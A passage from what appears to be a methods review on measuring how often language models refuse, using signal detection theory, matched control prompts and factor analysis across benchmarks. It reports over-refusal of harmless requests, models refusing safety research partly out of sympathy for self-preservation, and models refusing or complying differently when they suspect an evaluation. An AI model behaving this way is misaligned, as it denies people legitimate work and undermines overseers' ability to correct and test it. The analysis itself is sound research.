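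XSTest soon became too easy. By 2024, models such as Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all its safe prompts. If a model makes no mistakes, its score depends only on the number of prompts. Any model that handles all 450 correctly gets a d′ of 5.69, so the test can't rank two such models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary classification tasks. Llama 2 13B refused to rate the offensiveness of a text in 87% of cases, while Qwen 2.5 32B never refused, so its threshold can't be estimated.

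One of XSTest's safe prompts asks for the best way to gut a fish. Most people would agree that a model should answer it. But if a model refused out of concern for fish, XSTest would count the refusal as an error. The label "safe" includes a moral judgement about what people may do to fish, and a benchmark can't detect a moral commitment if it scores refusals based on that commitment as errors.

### OR-Bench

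Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and then rewrite each one into five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. For instance, a question about breaking into a house became one from somebody locked out of their own home. Three models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. A prompt they rejected could still be included if they found a lightly moderated model's answer to it safe.

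The benchmark contains 80,000 supposedly harmless prompts. The researchers also made a harder set of about 1,000, called Hard-1K, from prompts that at least three large models had refused, and a set of about 600 harmful prompts. They ranked 32 models by refusals on the harmful set and again by refusals on Hard-1K. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that most models gained safety by refusing more harmless requests.

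Signal detection theory makes this conclusion more precise. If we calculate z(H) and z(F) for many models, the covariance between them is

Cov[z(H), z(F)] = Var(c) − Var(d′)/4

H and F would rise and fall together perfectly if models differed only in threshold, whereas F would fall as H rose if they differed only in sensitivity. A positive correlation means that the standard deviation of the thresholds is more than half that of the sensitivities. A correlation as high as 0.89 means that differences in threshold dominate, though sensitivities may still differ.

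The change in refusals between two releases of GPT-3.5 was almost entirely a change in threshold. Between an early 2023 release and a 2024 one, refusals of Hard-1K prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, and refusals of harmful prompts fell from 94.7% to 62.1%. The threshold rose from −0.90 to 0.42, while d′ barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.45. By this measure, OpenAI had made the model more willing to answer but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

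On the full set of 80,000 prompts, by contrast, the harmless refusal rate fell from 34.7% to 0.9%, and d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.67. The selection of the hard prompts may explain part of the difference. Refusals by the 2024 release helped determine which prompts counted as hard, but refusals by the 2023 release did not, which biases the comparison against the 2024 release. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that rates on Hard-1K are amplified and that the full set is closer to normal use. Other benchmarks select prompts in similar ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses models' internal representations to find harmless prompts near the boundary between answering and refusing, and models refuse these more often than prompts from OR-Bench's general pool.

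### Who decides what is harmless?

OR-Bench's labels are fairly accurate on average. In a check against reference labels, the three-model vote was right 93% of the time and a human expert 94%. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. But 1.8% of the benchmark's 80,000 prompts is 1,440, more than Hard-1K contains. Hard-1K probably has a much larger share of harmful prompts, because its prompts were chosen for being refused and models tend to refuse harmful prompts.

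Such errors distort both quantities. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. If a fifth of the prompts labeled harmless are actually harmful, its measured over-refusal rate is 27%. Its measured d′ is 2.26 instead of 2.93, and its c is −0.52 instead of −0.18, so the model looks less sensitive to harm and more inclined to refuse than it is.

Some disagreements about labels reflect different standards rather than errors. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a fourth judge but dropped it as too conservative, since it agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts. For instance, it objected to a request for ways of making money that might be morally ambiguous but not necessarily illegal. As a test subject, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of Hard-1K. This could be severe over-refusal or a stricter standard applied fairly consistently. The benchmark can't distinguish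 between these, because its labels come from judges with a looser standard.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three judges, yet it refused 88% of Hard-1K. The other two may have outvoted it on some of these prompts, but it probably judged many of them safe and refused them anyway. If so, a model can refuse a request that it judges harmless.

Whether a response is acceptable also depends on where people use the model. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* argues that evaluators should write down the expected response to each prompt before testing, since there may be good reasons for a consumer chatbot and a public information service to treat the same words differently. The expected response might be a limited answer, a clarifying question or a referral to a human official. H and F cannot represent these responses because they sort every prompt into one of two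 groups.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many newer benchmarks are designed to test both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026) describes two of them. FalseReject covers 44 safety categories with paired data, and FORTRESS matches adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and political violence with harmless counterparts.

OR-Bench still separates current models. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran it on 17 open models that accept both text and images. They tested some models with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. With text-only prompts, refusal rates on the hard harmless prompts ranged from 3.5% to 87.4%. The published rates on harmless and harmful prompts have a rank correlation of about 0.80, not far below the original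 0.89. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3.8-27B raised its threshold from about −1.5 to −0.6 and its d′ from about 1.3 to 1.7.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such trade-off. Across 72 models, the rate at which models carried out harmful instructions had almost no correlation with over-refusal (−0.099). The paper concludes that the safest models didn't achieve their scores by refusing indiscriminately. That seems right for most of them, since average over-refusal was only 11.9%. But thresholds still differed between models. By the covariance formula, a correlation near zero means that thresholds varied about half as much as sensitivities. Some models were still cautious, including Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

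Some models refuse so many harmless biology requests that their refusals hardly track risk. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of prompts written to be legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of borderline requests, which gives a d′ of about −0.15 if the borderline requests are treated as the more harmful group. Across all models, the refusal rate was 30.2% under a strict definition and 47.3% when partial compliance and failures to respond also counted.

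*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the new single-field benchmarks. The researchers collected 2,306 harmful health requests from seven existing datasets and sorted them into seven categories, such as self-harm, drug abuse and health privacy. They used a model with few restrictions to rewrite these as harmless requests, then kept the 31,920 rewritten prompts that at least four of seven moderation models classed as not harmful. They tested 30 models and put the prompts that at least ten of them refused into a hard set of about 1,000.

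On that hard set, GPT-5 refused 66.8% of prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Gemini 3 Pro refused 46.9%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the highest rate, 81.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max had the lowest, 0.1%. The researchers used the same 30 models to help choose the prompts and then to compare refusal rates, so these figures exaggerate how often models refuse ordinary health questions. The models also date from 2025 and are several generations behind the current ones.

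The labels are again debatable. People checked a sample of the original harmful requests and their categories, but the moderation models classified the rewritten prompts as harmless or harmful. One prompt is a request for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy is the examination of skin under magnification, so this sounds like a request for help faking evidence about a mole. Fifteen models refused it, and each refusal counted as an error.

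Counting refusal keywords misses replies that fail to answer without openly refusing. The researchers found almost no refusal keywords in Qwen-Max's replies, which gave it a near-perfect score. But when they had another model judge helpfulness, only about 70% of the replies contained a full or partial answer. The remaining 30% or so didn't supply what the user asked for, and hardly any of them contained the keywords. Safe-completion training will probably make such replies more common.

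Refusal counts also don't measure how badly a refusal affects the user. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what medical chatbots leave out, objects that over-refusal scores weight declining to tell a joke the same as declining to triage a patient. This is only a small problem for measuring propensity, since c is meant to describe how often a model refuses. It is a larger problem if someone treats a low over-refusal rate as evidence that the model is safe for patients.

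### How much the threshold moves

A refusal threshold describes a model in a particular setting. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured both the threshold and sensitivity to harm in 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, under different system prompts. They used eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. They wrote each kind at three levels of detail, from vague advice to explicit rules with a default for doubtful cases.

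The refusal threshold c averaged 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36. Sensitivity rose only from 2.36 to 2.41 between the vaguest and most explicit prompts, which was not statistically significant. Both quantities still depended far more on the model than on the system prompt. General refusal propensity therefore appears to differ between models, but a developer can shift it with a few sentences in the system prompt.

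The evidence is weaker for the newest models. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. Their automated judge agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 replies, and most of the disagreements involved safe partial help. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions, which made up about a third of all replies, as non-refusals.

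Even an input with no content can move the refusal threshold. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a blank white image to requests that never mentioned a picture, the threshold clearly shifted in 17 of 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. One small model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. The blank image presumably didn't change this model's values, but its safety score would have improved if only refusals of harmful requests had been counted.

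### Calculating the two quantities for each domain

The same formulas work within a single category of harm if it has both harmful and harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues report refusal rates by category, which give the following values for Llama 3 70B and the 2024 release of GPT-3.5. Each pair of percentages gives the refusal rate for harmless prompts, then for harmful ones.

| Domain | Llama 3 70B: refusals | d′ | c | GPT-3.5: refusals | d′ | c |
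|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 46.5%, 96.2% | 1.86 | −0.84 | 13.7%, 61.5% | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| Privacy | 46.6%, 85.7% | 1.15 | −0.49 | 22.2%, 68.3% | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| Self-harm | 39.1%, 95.7% | 1.99 | −0.72 | 14.4%, 88.0% | 2.24 | −0.06 |
| Sexual content | 18.9%, 44.3% | 0.74 | 0.51 | 2.5%, 64.6% | 2.33 | 0.79 |

Llama's refusal threshold is lower in all four domains, by 0.70 on average, which is what a higher general refusal propensity would produce. The gap is widest for illegal activity, at 1.24, so Llama seems especially ready to refuse there, even after allowing for its general caution. The over-refusal rates alone don't show all of this, because Llama refuses harmless prompts about illegality and privacy almost equally often but separates harmful from harmless requests much better for illegality.

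These estimates are rough. The published percentages imply that the harmful set for illegal activity has only about fifty prompts, and that Llama answered two of them. If it had answered three, its d′ in that domain would have been 1.66 instead of 1.86. As in the log-odds model, comparing two models on the same prompts is safer than comparing two domains within one model.

This evidence doesn't show that Llama's low threshold for illegality is a value, because a low threshold in one domain, like a high β, may be only a reluctance to deal with the subject. OR-Bench has no category for animals, but suppose researchers built one and found a model that refused 95% of the harmful prompts and 60% of the harmless ones. Its c would be −0.95. If its thresholds in other domains were all near zero, we could say that it was unusually ready to refuse requests about animals. But it would turn away many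 people who mean animals no harm. It might refuse to tell a farmer how to put down a badly injured hen quickly, which would leave the bird in pain.

High sensitivity in the domain would be better evidence of a moral commitment, because the model would then be refusing the harmful requests in particular. It still wouldn't be enough, because a model that merely followed the law or reacted to violent words would also get a high d′ if illegality or such words distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

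A real concern for animals could even lower a model's d′. If a benchmark labelled the chicken farmer's request harmless, a model that refused it because of the birds would have a higher F, and so a lower d′ and a lower c, than a model that gave the birds no weight. It would appear worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and more prone to refuse in general.

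## Matched control prompts

A matched control prompt removes the morally relevant feature of the original but keeps the rest, including cues such as violent words that might trigger a refusal on their own. If a model refuses the original more often than the control, the feature is the likely cause. Researchers also don't have to decide which prompt a model should refuse, so they don't risk counting a moral commitment, such as concern for chickens, as an error.

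### Building a pair

Researchers first choose the feature, which for the chicken farmer is the harm that crowding does to the birds. The control then reverses the request, so "Write a plan to increase stocking density from 15 to 20 birds per square metre" becomes "Write a plan to reduce stocking density from 20 to 15 birds per square metre". The topic, tone and length stay the same, as does the technical risk, since neither plan contains dangerous knowledge. Both densities should also be below the legal cap. If the cap is 18 birds, the first plan leads to a breach and the second ends one.

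Some researchers limit how far the wording may differ. In their work on refusal inside the network, Son and colleagues kept a control only if at least half of the distinct words in the pair appeared in both prompts. The farmer's two prompts share 13 of 15 distinct words, or 87%.

The two prompts differ in more than the harm to the birds, because reducing the density also earns the farmer less money. A second control could ask how to grow lettuce seedlings closer together, which keeps the commercial aim but changes the topic. If a model refuses the original prompt far more often than either control, neither the aim nor the topic is enough to explain the refusals, and harm to the birds becomes the more likely reason.

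Suppose researchers write 100 prompt pairs about animals, and a model refuses 70 of the originals and 20 of the controls. The gap is 50 percentage points. A model that refused everything would have no gap, so general refusal propensity alone can't explain the 50-point difference. But a model that responds strongly to every kind of harm could have the same gap.

### Comparing the gap with other domains

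Researchers can check for this by writing pairs in other domains, such as privacy and fraud, and subtracting one gap from the other. Statisticians call the result a difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example:

| | Refused with the feature | Refused without it | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 70% | 20% | 50 | 2.23 |
| Other domains | 60% | 20% | 40 | 1.79 |
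| Difference | | | 10 | 0.44 |

The model responds to harm in general, and somewhat more strongly to harm to animals. The domain-specific excess is 10 points, or about 0.44 in log-odds.

In the log-odds model, only the severity term, with its weight w, differs within a pair, so the excess is

D = w(m, animals) · Δs(animals) − w(m, other) · Δs(other)

where Δs is the difference in severity between the original and the control. D therefore reflects a difference in weights only if the pairs in both domains differ equally in severity. If the animal pairs differed by 25% more, a model with the same weight in every domain would have gaps of 1.79 and 2.24, and the whole excess would come from the choice of prompts.

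Comparing models on the same pairs controls for differences in severity, because these change both models' ratios by the same factor. In the example, the animal gap is 1.25 times the other gap. If a second model's ratio were 0.8, the first model would give animals relatively more weight than the second does.

An excess of 10 points is also hard to detect. If researchers treat the replies as independent, 100 pairs per domain give a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to 27 points. They would need roughly 300 pairs per domain for the interval around an excess of this size to exclude zero.

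### Why the scale matters

Gaps in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100% because refusal rates can't go past those limits. Suppose a different model tends to refuse prompts about farming, including 85% of the animal controls. Its animal gap can't exceed 15 points, however strongly harm to the birds affects its refusals. If it refuses 97% of the originals, the gap is 12 points, against 40 points in other domains, which would suggest that harm to animals has unusually little effect on its refusals. In log-odds, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 1.74 and 1.79.

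But a few replies can still change the log-odds substantially when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%. Two more refusals out of 100 would raise this model's animal gap from 1.74 to 2.86, so researchers should also report the original percentages.

### Just and unjust rules

In their study of unjust rules, Pattison and colleagues use controls to test whether models respond to a moral feature, in this case whether a rule deserves obedience. They had an AI model write 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help evading a rule. In one of the five families of cases, the control, the rule is just and properly applied. Each of the other four has a different justification for evading the rule: the authority behind it is illegitimate, its content is indefensible, its application is unfair, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. One example of indefensible content is a workplace ban on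 wearing red that serves no safety or branding purpose. The rules come from 19 types of authority, including national governments, landlords, religious groups and social clubs.

Automated checks removed cases in which the user's method, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse, and cases in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly unjust rule. Two human reviewers then passed 98% of a sample of 200 cases.

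Pattison and colleagues ran 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They counted a reply as help only if it contained advice the user could act on, so sympathy and suggestions to consult a lawyer counted as refusals. By this standard, the models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade defeated rules and 4.2% of the controls. Whether the rule was just evidently made a difference, but the models refused most requests of both kinds.

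The models could have refused some requests because of danger rather than because of rules. The researchers flagged 57.4% of the defeated-rule cases as "dual-use", meaning that a helpful answer would require knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as knowledge of weapons or fraud. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining cases. The gap between defeated rules and controls was 33.3 points in the cases without dangerous knowledge and 9.2 points in the dual-use cases.

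The size of that contrast depends partly on the scale. The published figures imply that, without a dual-use problem, models helped with about 40% of defeated-rule cases and 7% of controls. With one, they helped with about 13% and 4%. In log-odds, the gaps are roughly 2.2 and 1.4. A dual-use problem still seems to weaken the response to unjust rules, but much less on this scale than in percentage points.

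The controls are separate stories rather than edited copies of the other cases, and they were written under instructions not to make the user too sympathetic. Models may therefore have helped more with defeated rules partly because the users in those cases were easier to pity. A closer match would keep the same tenant, landlord and plan, and change only whether the landlord's rule is fair. The study also has no second moral domain, so we can't tell from it whether models give the justice of rules more weight than they give other considerations.

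#### Recognizing an unjust rule and refusing anyway

A model's reply may acknowledge that a rule is unjust and still refuse the request. Pattison and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply considered the reasons against obeying the rule. By that measure, 57.5% of replies about defeated rules did so, as did 56.5% of the refusals among them. The researchers conclude that models' refusals are decoupled from their capacity to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

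The true share is probably below 57.5%, because the judge overcounted replies that engaged with the case against the rule. Two people checked 200 of its classifications. They agreed closely with it on whether a reply helped, deflected or flatly refused, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On engagement, the scores were only 0.59 and 0.51. The judge also overused a separate flag for refusals that cited some harm unrelated to the rule, where the scores were 0.56 and 0.50. Its negative verdicts were much more reliable. The reviewers' consensus matched 96% of them for engagement and all of them for harm.

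The corresponding engagement figure for controls was 4.5%, but this is a poor baseline because a just rule has no defect for the model to discuss, and the judge knew which cases were controls.

#### Grok-4 and GPT-5.4

Grok-4 helped most often, with 58.0% of the defeated-rule cases and 33.5% of the controls. Its gap of 24.5 points is larger than the pooled gap of about 20 points, which might suggest that it was better than most models at telling just rules from unjust ones. Sensitivity, or d′, points the other way. Pattison and colleagues don't report d′, but if requests to evade just rules are treated as the ones to refuse, the published rates imply these values:

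| | Refused, just rules | Refused, defeated rules | Gap in points | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 configurations, pooled | 95.8% | 75.4% | 20.4 | 1.04 | −1.21 |
| Grok-4 | 66.5% | 42.0% | 24.5 | 0.63 | −0.11 |

Grok-4's gap is larger because its refusal rates are near the middle of the scale, where the same difference in evidence produces a bigger difference in percentages. Pooling models with different thresholds usually lowers d′ below the average of the models' own values, so that average was probably higher than 1.04. But the two thresholds are far apart, which makes the difference in d′ less certain.

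Grok-4 helped with unjust rules 1.7 times as often as with just ones, so Pattison and colleagues go too far when they say it doesn't distinguish between them. Their broader point, that it was more permissive rather than more discriminating, fits the calculation.

The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the defeated-rule cases, so the gap between their help rates on these cases and on controls could not exceed 11 points, however well they told the rules apart. A model that helped with 10% of defeated-rule cases and 1% of controls would have a gap of only nine points but a d′ of 1.04, well above Grok-4's. The low rates therefore show that these configurations readily refused to help people break rules, but not how much a rule's justice affected those refusals.

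### The same petition in different countries

Much closer matches are possible when researchers can change a feature by swapping a few words. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests about lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organizing a petition about pensions. Each came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, which made 216 prompts in all. Only the names of the cities and the government changed. They sent these to ten models, including four developed in China and four in the United States, and counted explicit refusals:

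| Developer's country | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General refusal propensity can't explain the difference within either row, because the same models answered otherwise identical requests. In one case, the Chinese model Kimi wrote a plan for organizing a petition in Canadian cities but declined to write one for Chinese cities and recommended official channels.

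The data clearly show that both groups of models treat China differently, but not which group does so more strongly. The gap between China and the fictional place is 58 points for the Chinese models and 23 points for the American ones. In log-odds, the gaps are 2.7 and 4.4, which reverses the order. But the American log-odds figure depends on a single refusal in 288 replies about fictional places, and a second refusal would have reduced it to 3.7.

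Liu and colleagues also compared how much organizing raises refusals in political and apolitical requests. The Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of political requests for help organizing other people, compared with 32.6% of political requests for help researching or writing something alone. They refused more than half of the organizing requests that supported the government, so they weren't merely blocking criticism. For apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive, organizing raised refusals by only 8 points. The increase was therefore about 19 points larger for politics, which suggests that these models respond to political organizing in particular. However, there were just 12 apolitical prompts, and 8 points corresponds to about two replies.

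A looser comparison, of 58 harmful political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity, was inconclusive. The difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but almost a quarter of all the ways of dividing the eight models into two equal groups gave a result at least that large (p = 0.243). When the researchers left out two American models, the 18.4-point figure fell to −0.9.

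The scoring rules also affect the measured refusal rates. Liu and colleagues counted a block by a platform's content filter as a refusal, so some of the 86.1% may not reflect the models' own dispositions. They didn't count deflections, which made up 2% of the Chinese models' political replies in English but 23% in Chinese. Partly for this reason, the gap in explicit refusals between China and foreign countries was 42 points smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese.

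### AI agents asking for power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) comes closer to a full difference-in-differences. It has 576 AI-written requests from users who want to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take power from another person or group. None of these requests names a method, so a model can't refuse because the method is illegal or dangerous. Another 192 requests serve as controls. They don't shift power but are the kinds of requests models often refuse, such as dark fiction. The researchers then rewrote most of the requests so that the user was an AI agent instead of a human, and sent both versions to 24 models. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained nothing significant that advanced the user's goal.

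The models tended to refuse AI agents more often than humans, whatever the request. Replacing the human with an AI agent multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.43 in the control requests and by 2.13 in requests to take power from others. In log-odds these effects are 0.36 and 0.76, an excess of about 0.40, so nearly half of the extra reluctance to help AI agents take power is also present when no power is at stake. To test the excess across all the power-related requests, Martorell and colleagues counted how often a verdict changed towards refusal rather than away from it, and found a clear difference from the controls (p < 0.001).

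Without the controls, the refusal rates for power-related requests would have been hard to interpret, because models that refused many requests of one type usually refused many of the others (rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.88). The higher refusal rate for AI agents avoids this problem because each model is compared with itself. Models might give weight to keeping power away from AI systems, or they might follow a narrower rule about agents that ask for it. Rewriting each story for an AI user also required changing some details, which could have affected the replies.

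### Refusing safety research

Researchers can also change the purpose of a task while keeping the work the same. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute simulated an AI company in which a model works as a research assistant. The model might have to generate training data, summarize experiments or choose a monitoring system. In some scenarios, the work served a safety-related aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities without good cause. In others, it served an ordinary aim, such as improving a model's performance in mathematics.

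Of the four 2025 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, and they refused much more often for safety-related research than for general research. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less often for both kinds. Whether the research would alter the assistant itself or another model made no overall difference.

Both groups of scenarios used the same research activities, so a general reluctance to work on AI can't explain the contrast. The aim of the research seems to have mattered. This fits the models' stated reasons, which sometimes included that a model's self-preservation could be valid and worth keeping. But the models also objected to taking part in their own training without human oversight and to tasks that seemed too broad, and the comparison doesn't separate these concerns.

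It probably also overstates how often the two models would refuse safety research in general. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related aims after seeing earlier interactions with the models, to bring out unusual behaviour. Sonnet 4.5, which played the user, also sometimes made a harmless task more objectionable. For example, it turned a project on mathematical ability into one that taught models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping the pupils learn. When the researchers removed the instructions that encouraged such changes, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often as the assistant, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

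### When the match fails

Changing even a few words of a prompt can alter more than the researcher intended. Moving a petition from Toronto to Beijing changes the organizer's legal and practical risks, even if the user says the petition is lawful. A model might refuse because the organizer could go to prison, without sharing any government's view of protest. This could explain why American models also refused more requests about China. Researchers could test this by setting the same petition in another country where organizers face similar risks.

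Swapping names can also make a story less believable. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests models by swapping the countries in prompts about international conflicts. Qwen3.5-122B fully refused only one of the two versions in 18.0% of pairs, and rejected the premise of only one in 22.3%. The paper suggests that some of the disparity may come from how plausible each version seems rather than from a preference for one country, but it hasn't yet tested this directly with human ratings.

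The controls must also match the originals in background information. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German about Swiss referendums but only 13% when the prompt included the full context. If the researchers writing about chickens explained the farmer's circumstances only in the controls, that difference alone could produce a large gap in refusal rates.

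Familiarity is harder to check. One prompt in a pair may resemble the harmful requests in a model's training data more than the other does. A request to torment a dog probably resembles them more than a request to groom one, so a refusal may reflect only a narrow trained rule. Public benchmarks make this worse. Liu and colleagues took their non-political requests from AdvBench, published in 2023, and most of their political ones from a 2026 test, so models have had much longer to learn the non-political requests. Using prompts that developers haven't seen reduces the risk, and Martorell and colleagues plan to put an identifying string in their dataset so that people can detect it in training data.

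### Suspicion that the prompt is a test

The morally relevant feature may also make a prompt look like a safety test. A model that recognizes the test may refuse because it has learned what evaluators want, which would inflate the gap in refusal rates between the prompt and its control. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied this in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose 55 harmful prompts that often led the model to mention a test, and ran each one 500 times. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety.

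Effects of this size could be mistaken for a moral commitment. Suppose a model suspects a safety test in 10% of its replies to the controls and 40% of its replies to the originals, and the harm affects its replies in no other way. If it refuses 79.8% of the time when it suspects a test and 34.7% of the time when it doesn't, it would refuse 39% of the controls and 53% of the originals, a gap of nearly 14 points due entirely to suspicion.

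This calculation assumes that suspicion causes the refusals, which the rates don't establish. A prompt about bombs may cause both the suspicion and the refusal, and Zhuang and Aranguri describe the link in these data as a correlation. Suspicion can also bias refusal rates downward. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they detect a test and real consequences seem absent.

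One response is to compare only replies that don't mention a test. But this requires detecting those mentions, and two scoring methods can give very different results. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge using a scale from 0 to 100 found signs of test awareness in roughly 57% to 67% of replies from several trained versions of the Olmo 3 model. With a more conservative scale from 0 to 3, it found them in about 3% to 6%. Leaving out replies may also distort the comparison, since the remaining original prompts could be unusually mild.

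Another approach is to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether the refusals disappear. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it might be in a test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level for other text almost eliminated such remarks. In the model QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, but they fell even in replies that had never mentioned a test, and the written remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease. Some of the neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned while the remarks stayed rare. A drop in refusals after such an intervention therefore doesn't show how many of them depended on suspicion.

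Researchers can at least give both prompts in a pair the same format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that internal signals earlier work had interpreted as test awareness mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks. A shared format would keep this cue from differing within a pair, but the model could still recognize a test from the content of the request. The difference-in-differences removes most of the effect of suspicion if the harmful feature raises suspicion by the same amount in every domain and suspicion affects refusals equally in each. But if requests about tormenting animals look more like a test than requests about fraud do, suspicion will still cause some of the apparent excess in refusals for animals.

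## Factor analysis across safety benchmarks

Factor analysis compares many models on many tests, whereas matched controls compare prompts within one model. It uses the correlations between test scores to estimate how many separate traits the tests measure. If models differed only in their general readiness to refuse, one trait would account for all the correlations among refusal tests. If they also differed in their concern for animals, tests about animals would correlate with one another more strongly than that trait predicts.

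### From replies to factors

Psychologists developed these methods for people. To apply them to AI, researchers treat each language model as a test-taker and each prompt as a test item. The data form a response matrix with one row per model and one column per item. An entry is 1 if the model gave the reply that the benchmark rewards and 0 if it didn't. Benchmarks of harmful requests usually reward refusals, so a 1 on them usually means the model refused.

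Item response theory then turns each row into an estimate of a trait. The usual version is the two-parameter logistic model, whose formula appeared earlier in connection with capabilities:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

On a benchmark of harmful requests, the trait θ is a model's readiness to refuse, and almost every model refuses an easy item, which has a low difficulty b. The discrimination a is how sharply an item separates models with different θ, and is unrelated to sensitivity to harm (d′). If an item has b = 0 and a = 2, a model at θ = 1 refuses it 88% of the time and a model at θ = −1 refuses it 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. A program jointly estimates θ for all the models and a and b for all the items.

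Such estimates depend on which models took the test, as Voudouris and colleagues pointed out. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* and gave the same warning. On one benchmark, 67 of their 77 models gave safe replies to more than 95% of the prompts, yet the θ estimates for those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That spread depends on the few prompts where the models still disagreed.

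Fitting the formula to several benchmarks gives each model one θ per benchmark, and researchers can then calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across models. They can use factor analysis to try to explain these correlations with a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called latent factors. A benchmark's loading on a factor is the strength and sign of the link between them. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

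Suppose two tests that reward refusing harmful requests load on a factor at 0.9 and 0.8, and a test that rewards answering harmless requests loads on it at −0.7. The two harmful-request tests should correlate at 0.72 with each other, and at −0.63 and −0.56 with the harmless-request test. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so this factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three tests, or 65% on average.

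With more than one factor, the data no longer determine the loadings uniquely. Suppose two tests about animals load 0.8 on the first factor and zero on the second, while two tests about privacy load zero on the first and 0.8 on the second. The tests then correlate at 0.64 within each domain and at zero between domains. The same correlations follow if all four tests load about 0.57 on one factor, while on the other the animal tests load 0.57 and the privacy tests −0.57. In the first description, models differ in their concern for animals and, separately, in their concern for privacy, whereas in the second they differ in their general readiness to refuse and in how they treat animals compared with privacy.

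Statisticians choose between such descriptions by rotating the factors, usually so that each test loads mainly on one of them. Some rotations also allow the factors to correlate. Rotation makes the result easier to read, but it can't show which description is true.

Researchers also need a rule for when to stop adding factors, since each new one improves the fit. Some rules measure how much the predicted correlations differ from the observed ones. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each extra parameter to a measure of poor fit, and researchers choose the model with the lowest total.

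### Separating a general factor from domain factors

Researchers who expect a general trait alongside several narrower ones can specify that structure in advance. In a bifactor model, every test loads on one general factor and one domain factor, and the factors don't correlate with one another. According to *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment*, Holzinger and Swineford originally proposed it to separate general intelligence from abilities in particular domains. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, use a version for single test items, which in log-odds is

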